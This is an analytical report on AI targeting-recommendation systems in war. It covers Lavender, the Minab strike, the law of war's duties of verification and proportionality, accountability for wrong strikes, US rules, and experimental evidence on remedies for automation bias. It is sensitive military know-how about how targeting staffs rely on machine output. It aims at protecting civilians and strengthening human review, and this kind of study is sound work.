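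Software could still have contributed. According to Futurism's summary of the New York Times report, investigators were asking whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame. Officials said the cause was ultimately human error, whatever the investigators found. In one sense this is always true, because people build the software and approve the strikes. But it doesn't settle whether a program had moved the compound up the priority list, whether a model had summarised the old record without mentioning its age, or whether the speed of the campaign left too little time to check.

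These explanations are compatible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as evidence that US forces failed to take all feasible precautions, a criticism that applies whether or not a model was involved. Software that compared recent images with old ones might have detected the new walls. The published evidence doesn't support either the people who blame AI for the deaths or those who say it had nothing to do with them.

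### What carries over to counter-terrorism

Lavender's reported error rate of 10% would not hold in most searches for a hidden cell, because real targets are much rarer in those searches than they were in Gaza. The IDF puts the number of Hamas militants in the tens of thousands. If Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of the roughly 2.26 million people who were not militants, it was wrong about one in 600 of them. At that rate, a search of a province of 2.3 million people for a cell of 100 would mark about 3,800 innocent people and at most 100 members, so at least 97% of the marks would be wrong. It would therefore be a serious mistake to approve the program for such a search because it had been 90% accurate in Gaza.

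The same kinds of mistake can still occur in counter-terrorism planning. People hunting for the courier in the white pickup may follow his phone after he has given it to his brother. They may also disagree about who belongs to the cell, as Lavender's users disagreed about who counted as a Hamas operative. One of those users asked whether the term covered a man who had left the organisation, or one who took no salary but helped with "all sorts of things". The diesel seller could fit the second description. Better software would not answer this question, because someone has to decide whom the law allows soldiers to attack.

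Minab is relevant to places rather than people. The house where soldiers found explosives three weeks ago may have new tenants, but the find is still in the database. Watching the compound for eleven days would protect its residents better than relying on an old file, provided that staff also check the old information that made the compound suspicious.

A counter-terrorism staff may also have the advantage of fewer targets to review. Late in the war in Afghanistan, Cox had few enough target files that he could often review each one. He thought this was the best practice but did not expect it in a war on the scale of Gaza. A command that hunts a small cell can still spend an hour on each nomination. It loses this advantage if software produces far more nominations and the command feels obliged to act on them. B. described this kind of pressure from superiors who shouted for more targets.

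### Who talks to reporters

Outsiders cannot inspect the Israeli systems, and RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that nobody can fully judge the reported claims without such access. It also finds that the evidence points to a military more interested in speed than in accuracy. Even less evidence was available early in the war, so the Lieber Institute's *Algorithms of War* (2024) had to rely on a few publicity pieces and some investigative reporting. Human Rights Watch (2024) used personal data about Gaza's residents that the Israeli military had apparently put online by mistake.

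Reports from different outlets may rely on the same sources. Fortune (2024) explains that the Guardian's accounts of Lavender came from +972, so the two are one investigation. The Post did its own interviews, but it and +972 both protect their sources, so readers can't tell whether the person who told the Post about the male-only check was also one of the six. People who talk to an investigative reporter are also more likely to be troubled by what they did. B. said he agreed to the interview partly because he feared that the bombing would endanger Israelis in the long run. But he and another source also defended the use of Lavender.

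Supporters of the tools also rely on selected information. In December 2023, OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* quoted Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, who stressed that an analyst reviews each of Gospel's suggestions. The Post later reported that Israeli intelligence had briefed him on its AI in 2021. He may have described the official procedure correctly, but he was briefed two years before the war in which officers say they abandoned that procedure.

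Israeli soldiers risk prosecution if they describe military technology without permission. The testimony exists partly because the military drafted people from civilian life after 7 October, including B. and D., who could compare what they saw with what they had expected. The special operations units that carry out many counter-terrorism raids are small and made up of long-serving professionals, so members who talk to a reporter are easier to identify and have more to lose.

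## What law and military rules ask of the person who approves

The Israeli officer who listened for a man's voice and then approved the target had completed a procedural step, but approval also has a legal purpose. The law of war, or international humanitarian law, gives duties to the people who plan and order attacks, and they can't transfer those duties to a program. Governments and their critics mostly agree on what the duties are, but disagree about whether an officer can fulfil them by reviewing machine recommendations if no further rules guarantee that she has time, evidence and knowledge of the system's faults.

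### The duties behind an approval

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out the duties most fully. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but both accept the core duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they join a treaty.

Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters, civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, and military objects. It is hard to apply to a clandestine cell because lawyers disagree about who counts as a fighter. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, a member of an armed group may be attacked at any time if his continuing job is to fight, while the group's cooks and fundraisers are protected unless they take a direct part in hostilities. The United States uses a broader test of membership. A developer who labels training data "member of the cell" is therefore adopting a disputed legal definition, perhaps without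 knowing it.

Verification is the duty most relevant to machine recommendations. Article 57 of the protocol requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to check that the target is lawful. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a staff that has watched a compound for eleven days must do more than a pilot under fire. If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, the protocol requires the attacker to presume that he is. The Pentagon's law of war manual has contained a similar presumption since July 2023. The ICRC says that commanders must assess the information available from all sources, and that a single program's output is unlikely to be enough. On that view, a match between two videos could justify watching the white pickup but not attacking it.

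Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no set formula for weighing one against the other. Software can forecast that an attack on a courier will kill two civilians, but the ICRC holds that a human must judge whether that is excessive. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that in March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats asked the Defense Secretary whether AI had any role in "making legal determinations" in the war with Iran.

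Doubt about identity also affects this calculation, because a collateral damage estimate counts the people near a target and assumes that the target himself is lawful. Suppose a command carries out 100 strikes on vehicles, each with an estimate of 0.2 civilian deaths, and 30 of the targeted drivers turn out to be civilians. The estimates add up to 20 civilian deaths, but including the drivers brings the total to 50, and only 70 of the strikes brought any military advantage. A commander who doesn't know how often identifications are wrong can't properly weigh harm against advantage, even if every estimate of bystander deaths is correct.

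### What a reasonable commander must know about errors

Courts don't judge a commander with hindsight. After the Second World War, an American tribunal acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully devastating northern Norway because he had honestly believed, on the information he had, that military necessity required it. The Yugoslavia tribunal set a more demanding test in its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The test was what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected.

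Neither judgment concerned software or set a percentage of certainty, but "reasonable use" suggests that a commander should know roughly how reliable his sources are. He would ask whether an informant had lied before, and he has the same reason to ask how often a program's matches have been wrong. He also needs an error rate for the conditions he faces, because a program's accuracy can vary widely. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reports that in early tests Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that Maven's rate fell to 30% in snowfall.

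A commander needs to know the base rate and the program's error rate in conditions like those of the strike, but doesn't need to understand the mathematics. If nobody has measured that error rate, the commander should treat the match as a lead. The ICRC holds that users must have some means of assessing a system's limits in the specific context of use. Holland Michel found that this becomes harder as systems grow more complex.

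A bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would allow the Defense Secretary to waive a ban on certain autonomous weapons only if, among other conditions, their error rate did not exceed that of trained human operators. Matching human accuracy is a sensible minimum for choosing a system, but it doesn't settle whether a particular strike is lawful. Even if analysts and a program are each wrong one time in five, staff must still make a phone call that could remove most of those errors.

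Good software also raises the standard for verifying targets. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that several targeting experts hope for software that would check targets against public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies to a human. Once such a check takes seconds, a commander who skips it will struggle to claim that he did everything feasible. A staff can therefore fail in its duty to verify by ignoring a program as well as by following it without question.

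### Counter-terrorism strikes outside armed conflict

All these rules apply only in armed conflict. Elsewhere, international human rights law governs killing by the state, and it is much stricter. Officials may intentionally use lethal force only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life, which normally means that the threat is imminent and that they can't arrest the suspect. Membership of a cell is not enough, so even if a program correctly identified the courier, the staff would still need evidence that he was about to kill someone. The limits on bystander deaths are also far tighter.

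Governments often dispute which rules apply. The United States has long claimed to be in an armed conflict, not confined to one country, with al-Qaeda and associated groups. Many lawyers reject this. The Trump administration makes a similar claim about drug cartels. US attacks on suspected traffickers in the Caribbean and the Pacific have killed more than 200 people, and Just Security treats these as killings of civilians outside any armed conflict. It also points out that the military AI bills before Congress deal only with the law of war.

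A command may use the same software platform on a battlefield and in a country at peace. A threshold chosen for a battlefield, where the law allows attacks on sleeping fighters, has no legal meaning in a country at peace. The staff would need a different question on the screen and probably a different program, and the approving commander would have to notice that the legal rules had changed.

### Whether a human decision is enough

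Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put the case for existing law simply to a Senate committee in spring 2026: "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. Defenders see the lack of explicit limits as a strength because the same duties apply whether the evidence comes from a satellite, an informant or a program, so lawyers don't have to write new rules for each invention. For example, an officer who approves targets without looking at them already violates the duty to verify them.

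Critics doubt that the human decision involves as much as this argument assumes. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that a human placed at the end of the process may be "ornamental rather than meaningful". In her view, people and software share the ability to decide, and the balance between them depends on how they work together. A program that chooses which forty vehicles an analyst sees has influenced the decision long before the commander approves it. The ICRC raises the related problem that a user may be unable to question an output because the program's assumptions are hidden from her. The legal scholars Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, whom Bode cites on cognitive bias, argue that pursuing speed endangers the precautions that protect civilians.

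In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, writes that officers absorb a program's categories without noticing, although lawyers imagine a rational person who controls her tools. Her example is a system that looks for threats in the way people walk. It may flag a disabled civilian because his gait was missing from the training data, and an officer who already expects an attack may also see a threat. The program hasn't formally classified the man as a fighter, but its output has affected how the officer classifies him.

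Defenders of these systems can reply that this ideal officer never existed. Human analysts also decide what a commander sees, and tired staffs approved bad strikes long before Maven. In the Israeli experiments, soldiers were warier of a program than of human analysts, which is evidence against assuming that officers simply obey software. On this view, people who want special limits on machine recommendations should show that software makes these problems worse.

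The critics' best answer is that a program can send the same mistake to every headquarters that uses it, while a careless analyst can spoil only a few folders in a night. They can also point out that the Pentagon may not keep the arrangement the defence depends on. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of the joint targeting doctrine, which it did not publish but Bloomberg reviewed. The revision describes humans initiating actions as current practice and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also warns staff against over-reliance on AI output and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

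Existing law is enough to condemn a blind approval, so no new treaty is needed for that. But the law is applied mainly afterwards, by investigators who often can't establish what the officer saw, and it sets no limit on how many nominations a night shift can review. The extra limits that critics want, such as time for deliberation and a second source for each output, are mostly instructions for carrying out existing duties, so they are easier to defend than a new prohibition and harder for a government to reject on principle.

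### Which rules reach software that only recommends

The most prominent US policy in this field does not cover most of the software that staffs use for targeting. Other texts cover it, but they are either general or unfinished.

| Text | Status | Covers software that only recommends targets? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Pentagon policy, update ordered in June 2026 | Only as part of a weapon system |
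| Joint targeting doctrine, April 2026 | Approved, unpublished | Yes, with a general caution |
| Senate defence bill, section 1647 | Proposed | Yes, if used in targeting |
| House defence bill, section 1524 | Proposed | Yes, explicitly |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Voluntary | Yes |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | No treaty | Not as a separate subject |

Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon updated it in January 2023 but left its core unchanged (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* allows a semi-autonomous weapon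 to find possible targets and rank them for its operator. If the same ranking program runs on a headquarters platform and a human passes the result to an aircraft, the program is not a weapon system and the directive doesn't apply.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, blame this gap on the assumption that software which only advises leaves human judgement intact. They want the Pentagon to bring such software under the directive and give it the same legal review as new weapons. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

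The Pentagon had an early opportunity to do this. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that President Trump had ordered a new version of the directive, with annual reviews of key guidance. He signed the order on 5 June. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports a 90-day deadline, which expired on 3 September. Nearly two weeks later, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) still treated the 2023 version as the one in force.

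Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's annual defence bill that would write Directive 3000.09 into law (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Unless the directive's scope is widened, this would also write the gap into law. But Section 1647 of the same bill covers military AI used in targeting. It would require testing in realistic conditions and training for personnel on when to question or override a system's outputs. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* adds that a central repository would record failures and near misses.

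Section 1647 defines human responsibility partly as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". This suits a weapon, but a program that recommends a target uses no force for the commander to terminate. The danger is that the commander will believe the recommendation. Section 1524 of the House bill fits this problem better. It would require the Pentagon to extend its policy to AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, although the Pentagon would still write the details.

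In October 2026 the final bill was still unsettled, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The House and Senate usually vote on a compromise in December or January. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

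### The Political Declaration, the UN talks and the September hearing

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. One provision says states should train the people who use these systems, or approve their use, to understand the systems' capabilities and limits. The training is meant to help them make judgements suited to the context and to reduce the risk of automation bias, which is over-reliance on a system's output. Including those who approve is useful because a commander may never touch the software. But the declaration isn't binding, and the provision addresses automation bias only through training, which doesn't give a hurried reviewer more time.

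The main UN talks, held in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, concern lethal autonomous weapons. The United States and some of its allies have proposed measures there to reduce automation bias among operators. These measures would apply to people who operate weapons, but not to analysts who work from a ranked list. The talks work by consensus, so one state can block an agreement. The expert group was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI in general, which can cover decision support but sets no binding limits on it.

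On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives that cannot pass legislation, held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio reports that witnesses said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions. The commission's hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), went beyond the directive by naming decision-support systems as a separate subject alongside autonomous targeting tools. The listed witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a governance institute and a university. None represented the Pentagon or a company that builds the software, so the commission could not press either for a system's error rate at the hearing.

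### Who answers for one wrong strike

Suppose the commander had ordered a missile strike on the white pickup and the driver was the diesel seller. The program gave the match a score of 0.8. An official at a higher headquarters had ruled that staff could treat any match above 0.75 as confirmed, after a test in which one in ten of those matches was wrong. The analyst left the score out of her nomination, and the lawyer didn't ask for the video.

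The state is responsible for the strike regardless of what any of them knew. Individual responsibility is harder to establish because prosecutors generally have to show that someone meant to attack civilians or was at least reckless about it, as the Yugoslavia tribunal held. A person who honestly believed that the driver was a courier lacks that intent.

The developer is the least likely to face a court. If it reported its test results truthfully, it had no part in deciding how many errors to tolerate. The case against it would be much stronger if it hid a known fault, but American law gives military contractors wide protection. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Victims' families sued the United States and companies involved in the ship's Aegis air-defence system. A federal appeals court rejected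 the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat.

The analyst wrongly presented a probable match as a fact. How serious that mistake was depends partly on whether the folder had a place for the score and whether her superiors had told her to omit it. She might be disciplined for neglecting her duty, but a war crimes charge is very unlikely. The lawyer only advises. He was wrong to accept a summary when the original video was available, though this would be easier to excuse if, under the rule, matches above 0.75 needed no further proof.

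The commander gave the order, so the duty to verify falls most clearly on him. If he knew the threshold's error rate and had time for another check, he probably didn't do everything feasible. If he saw only the label "the courier's pickup" in the folder, he may have acted reasonably on false information. His own superiors can be criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but only if there was a crime, and a chain of honest mistakes may not include one.

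The official who set the threshold is the hardest case. He knew more than anyone else about the errors. If commanders carried out 200 strikes under his rule, he could expect about 20 to hit the wrong person, while each commander could believe that his own strike was among the other 180. But he didn't plan or order any particular attack, and the law mostly applies to attacks one at a time. A prosecutor could argue that he became one of "those who plan" by setting a rule that replaced verification in every case, which is plausible but largely untested. The officers who reportedly lowered Lavender's threshold when they ran out of targets would be in a similar position.

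Responsibility for a mistaken strike can be hard to assign even when no software recommended the target. In the Kabul strike of August 2021, US forces mistook Zemari Ahmadi for a terrorist, though he had worked for an American aid organisation for 14 years, according to Just Security's *Questions to Investigate U.S. Drone Strike in Kabul* (2021). Seven of the ten people killed were children. The Air Force's inspector general found mistakes but no violation of law, and the Pentagon punished nobody. If software had recommended the target, investigators would also have had to consider the roles of its developer and the person who set its threshold.

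Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose that the Pentagon designate one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement that uses AI to generate or recommend targets. A bill by Senator Adam Schiff similarly calls for a designated commander. This would stop those involved from shifting blame to one another. It could also put the blame on an officer who had followed a bad rule in good faith, unless the rule's author had to sign for it too. Kelly's proposal to preserve records of targeting decisions would help establish whether the fault lay with the officer or the rule.

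Records are of little use without investigators. ProPublica's *Pete Hegseth "Defunded and Impeded" Efforts to Protect Civilians* reports that, according to current and former staff, the Pentagon had cut its programme for preventing and responding to civilian harm by about 90% by the time of the Minab strike. The few remaining staff had to monitor civilian harm as strikes increased.

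## Evidence on remedies: training, explanations and the design of review

Armed forces and researchers have proposed many ways to make human approval of a machine recommendation a real check. A command can train its staff, add explanations to the software's recommendations, hide each recommendation until the analyst has formed her own view, add a second reviewer or a critic, or slow the process down. Researchers have tested some of these remedies, mostly on doctors, students and people recruited online, but few of the tests involved military staff.

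A remedy that only makes people more suspicious will lead them to reject some good advice as well as some bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses a stricter standard that amounts to calibrated reliance. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, shows how a remedy can fall short of that standard. The researchers varied how finely they broke down an AI's advice and whether it came with an explanation in words. These changes affected how often participants followed the AI, but not how well they told good advice from bad. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to add an error as to remove one.

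How bad that ratio is depends on how often the AI was right. If it was right 70% of the time, participants rejected 32% of the wrong advice and 30% of the correct advice, which is hardly better than rejecting advice at random. If it was right 80% of the time, they rejected 49% of the wrong advice and 26% of the correct advice, so their review did filter out errors but also discarded a lot of correct advice.

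### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The shortfall was 0.27 when the task was to choose among fixed options, as a reviewer does when approving or rejecting a nomination. When the task was to create something, such as a text or an image, people with AI outperformed the better of the two by 0.19, though this gain could be due to chance.

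The result also depended on whether people or the AI did the task better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
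| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They suggest that the better people are at a task, the better they judge when to overrule the machine. If so, human review is least useful where the program outperforms people, as it may at counting vehicles in a night of video. Planning could become another such case. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the best of several AI tools drafted courses of action faster than military professionals and with fewer errors. That was the Air Force's own assessment, and a commander would have to know in advance which tool would perform best.

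Comparing the combination of human and machine with whichever did better alone is also somewhat unfair to the combination. The researchers learned which was better from the results, and in a small experiment the higher score is partly due to luck. Accuracy scores also usually treat all errors alike, whereas a staff may reasonably accept missing several couriers to avoid killing one diesel seller.

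Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. Teams of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, so better models had not removed the problem. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task, but the authors call this finding exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents found and read the papers, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage.

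### Training on a system's limits

Training should work by telling staff where a program fails, so that they check it there. The most direct evidence comes from recruitment. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies with 19,774 participants, describes a study by Kupfer and colleagues in which 93 people chose job candidates with an AI dashboard. Participants told about possible errors checked the AI's recommendations more thoroughly, and those who checked more thoroughly made better decisions. Stressing their responsibility for the decision made no significant difference. Warning a night shift that the program makes errors on dusty evening video might therefore help more than reminding them that the commander answers for the strike.

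Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people at least as well as knowledge of AI. In a study of 210 nurses and physicians, those with training in wound care were less likely to accept a program's false assessment of a wound. In another study, 40 students evaluating loans relied less on wrong predictions when the researchers gave them information about lending. For an analyst, the equivalent might be a week of training on how people in the district buy fuel, visit relatives and lend each other trucks.

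Experience alone is less reliable. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones. The order of lessons also matters. In an experiment that Romeo and Conti describe, people who saw a system's weaknesses first made fewer errors with it than people who saw its strengths first, but they came to underrate it. Officers who are taught the program's worst mistakes first may therefore ignore its warnings about children on a roof.

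None of these studies trained a targeting staff and then measured its decisions. The West Point study compared cadets with civilians but did not test a training course.

Training also goes out of date when the software changes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down, but did not explain it properly to pilots. Two crashes killed 346 people. Kahn and colleagues suggest that organisations may need to requalify users after their initial qualification.

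### Explanations and displayed confidence

An explanation should let a reviewer spot bad reasoning. If the program gives a dented tailgate as its reason for matching two pickups, the analyst can look for the dent. But people can also believe an answer simply because it comes with an explanation. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable but often don't make decisions more accurate. In one of their studies, with radiologists and cardiologists, explanations raised trust in the AI without improving diagnoses. In another, 92 radiologists read mammograms, some of them with heatmaps showing which areas had influenced the AI. The heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists looked at the highlighted areas and neglected the rest.

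*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared the accuracy of raters who labelled items with different kinds of AI help with that of raters who had none. When the AI was wrong, showing its verdict with its evidence and reasoning cut the odds of a correct label by more than half. A rater who would have been right 70% of the time unaided would then be right about 52% of the time. Showing the verdict alone did no statistically detectable harm, and neither did help that left the verdict out. This suggests that fluent summaries written by language models for target folders could make wrong recommendations more harmful. But in *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding a language model's analysis to predictions about people's incomes and reoffending did not significantly change accuracy or reliance.

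Tests on tasks closer to military work are more favourable to explanations. In several, participants manage a group of uncrewed vehicles and decide whether to accept the software's plan. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that showing the reasons for advice and its expected results usually helps people accept good advice and reject bad advice. But some studies found no benefit, and some found that people became more inclined to agree with the advice. *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, by Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, found that more information made people faster and raised their trust, but improved their decisions only when it came with a recommendation. This weakens the case for showing staff the evidence without the recommendation.

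The vehicle tasks may give better results because the user can check the explanation. If the explanation for why a boat will arrive first is that it is closer, the user can check the distance on the map. A maze experiment in Romeo and Conti's review supports this, since explanations reduced over-reliance when they made a hard task easier to check. If so, an explanation could help a user judge whether two videos show the same truck, but would help much less in judging why the driver stopped at the compound.

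*AutoAnalysis* found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, although the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. This needn't contradict Romeo and Conti. If the AI is usually right, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their average score, even if they accept more of its mistakes. This makes rare disasters more likely, such as a strike on a misidentified man, which the review exists to prevent. The same caution applies to the Israeli experiments, in which explanations reduced soldiers' aversion to the program.

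Displayed confidence has a similarly mixed record. It made no significant difference on average in the 2024 meta-analysis. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found no benefit from it in a vehicle task, although other information about the software's advice did help. But *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that displayed confidence helped people follow the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. A score of 0.8 can help in this way only if somebody has checked that about 80% of matches with that score are correct in the conditions the staff face.

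Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations matter mainly to the engineers who design and repair a system. He says users need to predict when it will fail, and that its reputation for being explainable may give them false assurance. He compares using such a system to working with a trained animal, whose handler can know its habits without being able to explain them. The comparison works for a detector that an analyst uses every night and sees fail. It works less well for judgements about couriers, because the analyst rarely learns which ones were wrong and so has little chance to learn the system's habits.

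### Judging before the advice appears

One remedy for anchoring is to make analysts record their own judgement before they see the machine's recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues, whose study Romeo and Conti review, tested this and two other designs with 199 people who chose substitutes for ingredients in meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. These designs reduced the acceptance of wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited most. Participants liked these designs less because they took more effort, so a command that chose its software by user preference might choose the wrong design.

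In other studies too, people who saw the AI's answer first were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. The effect was significant when people assessed a defendant's guilt. In the study of radiologists and cardiologists, showing the AI's answer first also drew doctors towards its mistakes, but it improved their overall accuracy. Doctors who gave their own answer first sometimes clung to it, or trusted the AI too much after it agreed with them.

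Deciding first is therefore a good rule where a wrong acceptance does far more harm than a wrong rejection, as in the approval of a strike. It makes less sense for sorting thousands of vehicles, since no analyst can form her own view of them all. It is also hard to keep the analyst's first judgment independent of the program. If she sees only flagged clips, she knows that the program detected something in each one, even when the screen hides the box and the score. To prevent this, the unit would have to mix in unflagged clips, which adds work.

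### A second reviewer or an assigned challenger

A second reviewer helps most if she brings separate evidence, as the arithmetic of rare targets showed. Few studies have tested this arrangement directly, and the best support is indirect, from *AutoAnalysis*, where dividing the work was associated with better results. The 2024 meta-analysis found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could have been due to chance. A command might use the program to trace the pickup's route while an analyst asks local police about the owner, without telling her the program's result.

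Giving two people the same screen is a weaker remedy. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes an experiment in which some flight crews had automated cues and others used a paper checklist. When the cues were wrong, the crews who had them took the wrong action more often and talked less with one another before deciding, so the automation weakened the safeguard that a second pilot provides. A headquarters could counter this by requiring the lawyer and the analyst to state their doubts before either sees the other's conclusion.

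An assigned challenger is an officer whose job is to argue that the nomination is wrong. This makes dissent somewhat easier socially, because nobody can accuse him of disloyalty for doing his job. But the role could become a ritual in which he raises objections, the others answer them, and the strike goes ahead. He needs the authority to send a case back and time to look for evidence. *Engaging with AI* tested a milder version, in which the software asked users reflective questions. The questions encouraged people to think about the AI's reasoning, but the researchers also saw users continue to follow the AI when it was wrong.

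A 2026 essay in War on the Rocks proposes having another AI do the challenger's job by continuously testing each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. Such a program could search for precedents or a protected building faster than an officer could. But if it uses the same target folder, it may accept the same false match, and staff may treat its lack of objections as a second approval. A command should measure how many known mistakes the program finds before relying on it.

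### Slower review for high-harm cases

More time helps people move away from a machine's suggestion. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, also covered in Romeo and Conti's review, people with less time to decide after seeing the AI's suggestion stayed closer to it, though less so in a task that required spatial reasoning. Two studies of predictions about students' performance likewise found that extra time weakened anchoring. Since a command can't spend an hour on every nomination, it could reserve that much time for cases in which a mistake would be worst.

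Those cases are hard to identify. A rule based only on the collateral damage estimate would send the compound with two undetected children on its roof through the fast queue. A safer rule would also slow the review when the identification rests on one source, when the data are old, or when the program is working in conditions where nobody has tested it. The reviewer must also be alert enough to use the extra time. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a test of undersea threat detection, tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. An officer at the end of a shift may therefore see less need for a second look, even though her fatigue makes one more important.

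The strongest objection is that delay can also lead to deaths. The courier may leave with a bomb while staff are still reviewing the evidence against him. Suppose that 100 cases qualify for an extra hour of review, and that 30 of the targets are innocent. In that hour, staff discover 15 of these mistakes, each of which would have killed three civilians, but 20 of the 70 real targets escape. The delay immediately saves 45 civilians, so it leads to more deaths than it prevents only if the men who escape go on to kill more than 2.25 people each, on average. That seems unlikely for a courier whom the drone can follow to his next stop, but it is very likely for a man driving a loaded truck bomb towards a market. A single waiting period for all high-harm cases would therefore be a mistake. Staff can safely spend another hour on a building unless the people or weapons inside are about to leave.

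### Patriot, Aegis and the *Vincennes*

Laboratory tests study one person at a screen. Kahn and colleagues study whole organisations by comparing the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, two American air-defence systems that do nearly the same job of tracking aircraft and missiles by radar. Crews of either system can identify targets by hand, let the system identify and rank them for a person to engage, or let it fire by itself unless someone stops it.

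Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, because an incoming ballistic missile leaves very little time. Critics said that training consisted of rote drills and gave little practice in judgement, and crews remembered the system's success in the 1991 Gulf War. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units twice mistook coalition aircraft for threats, killing three people. In some of that year's incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a human confirmed the wrong identification, a role close to that of an officer approving a nomination. A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a series of human and machine failures, including displays and software that did not suit the mission, so automation bias was only part of the cause.

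The Navy relied more on people. Several qualified sailors help to identify each aircraft, and they can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A training manual warns them that the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft may be malfunctioning. But scepticism about machines does not prevent mistakes if a frightened crew doubts a correct reading. The USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, was an Aegis ship. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, while the crew reported a descending military one. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, the year before.

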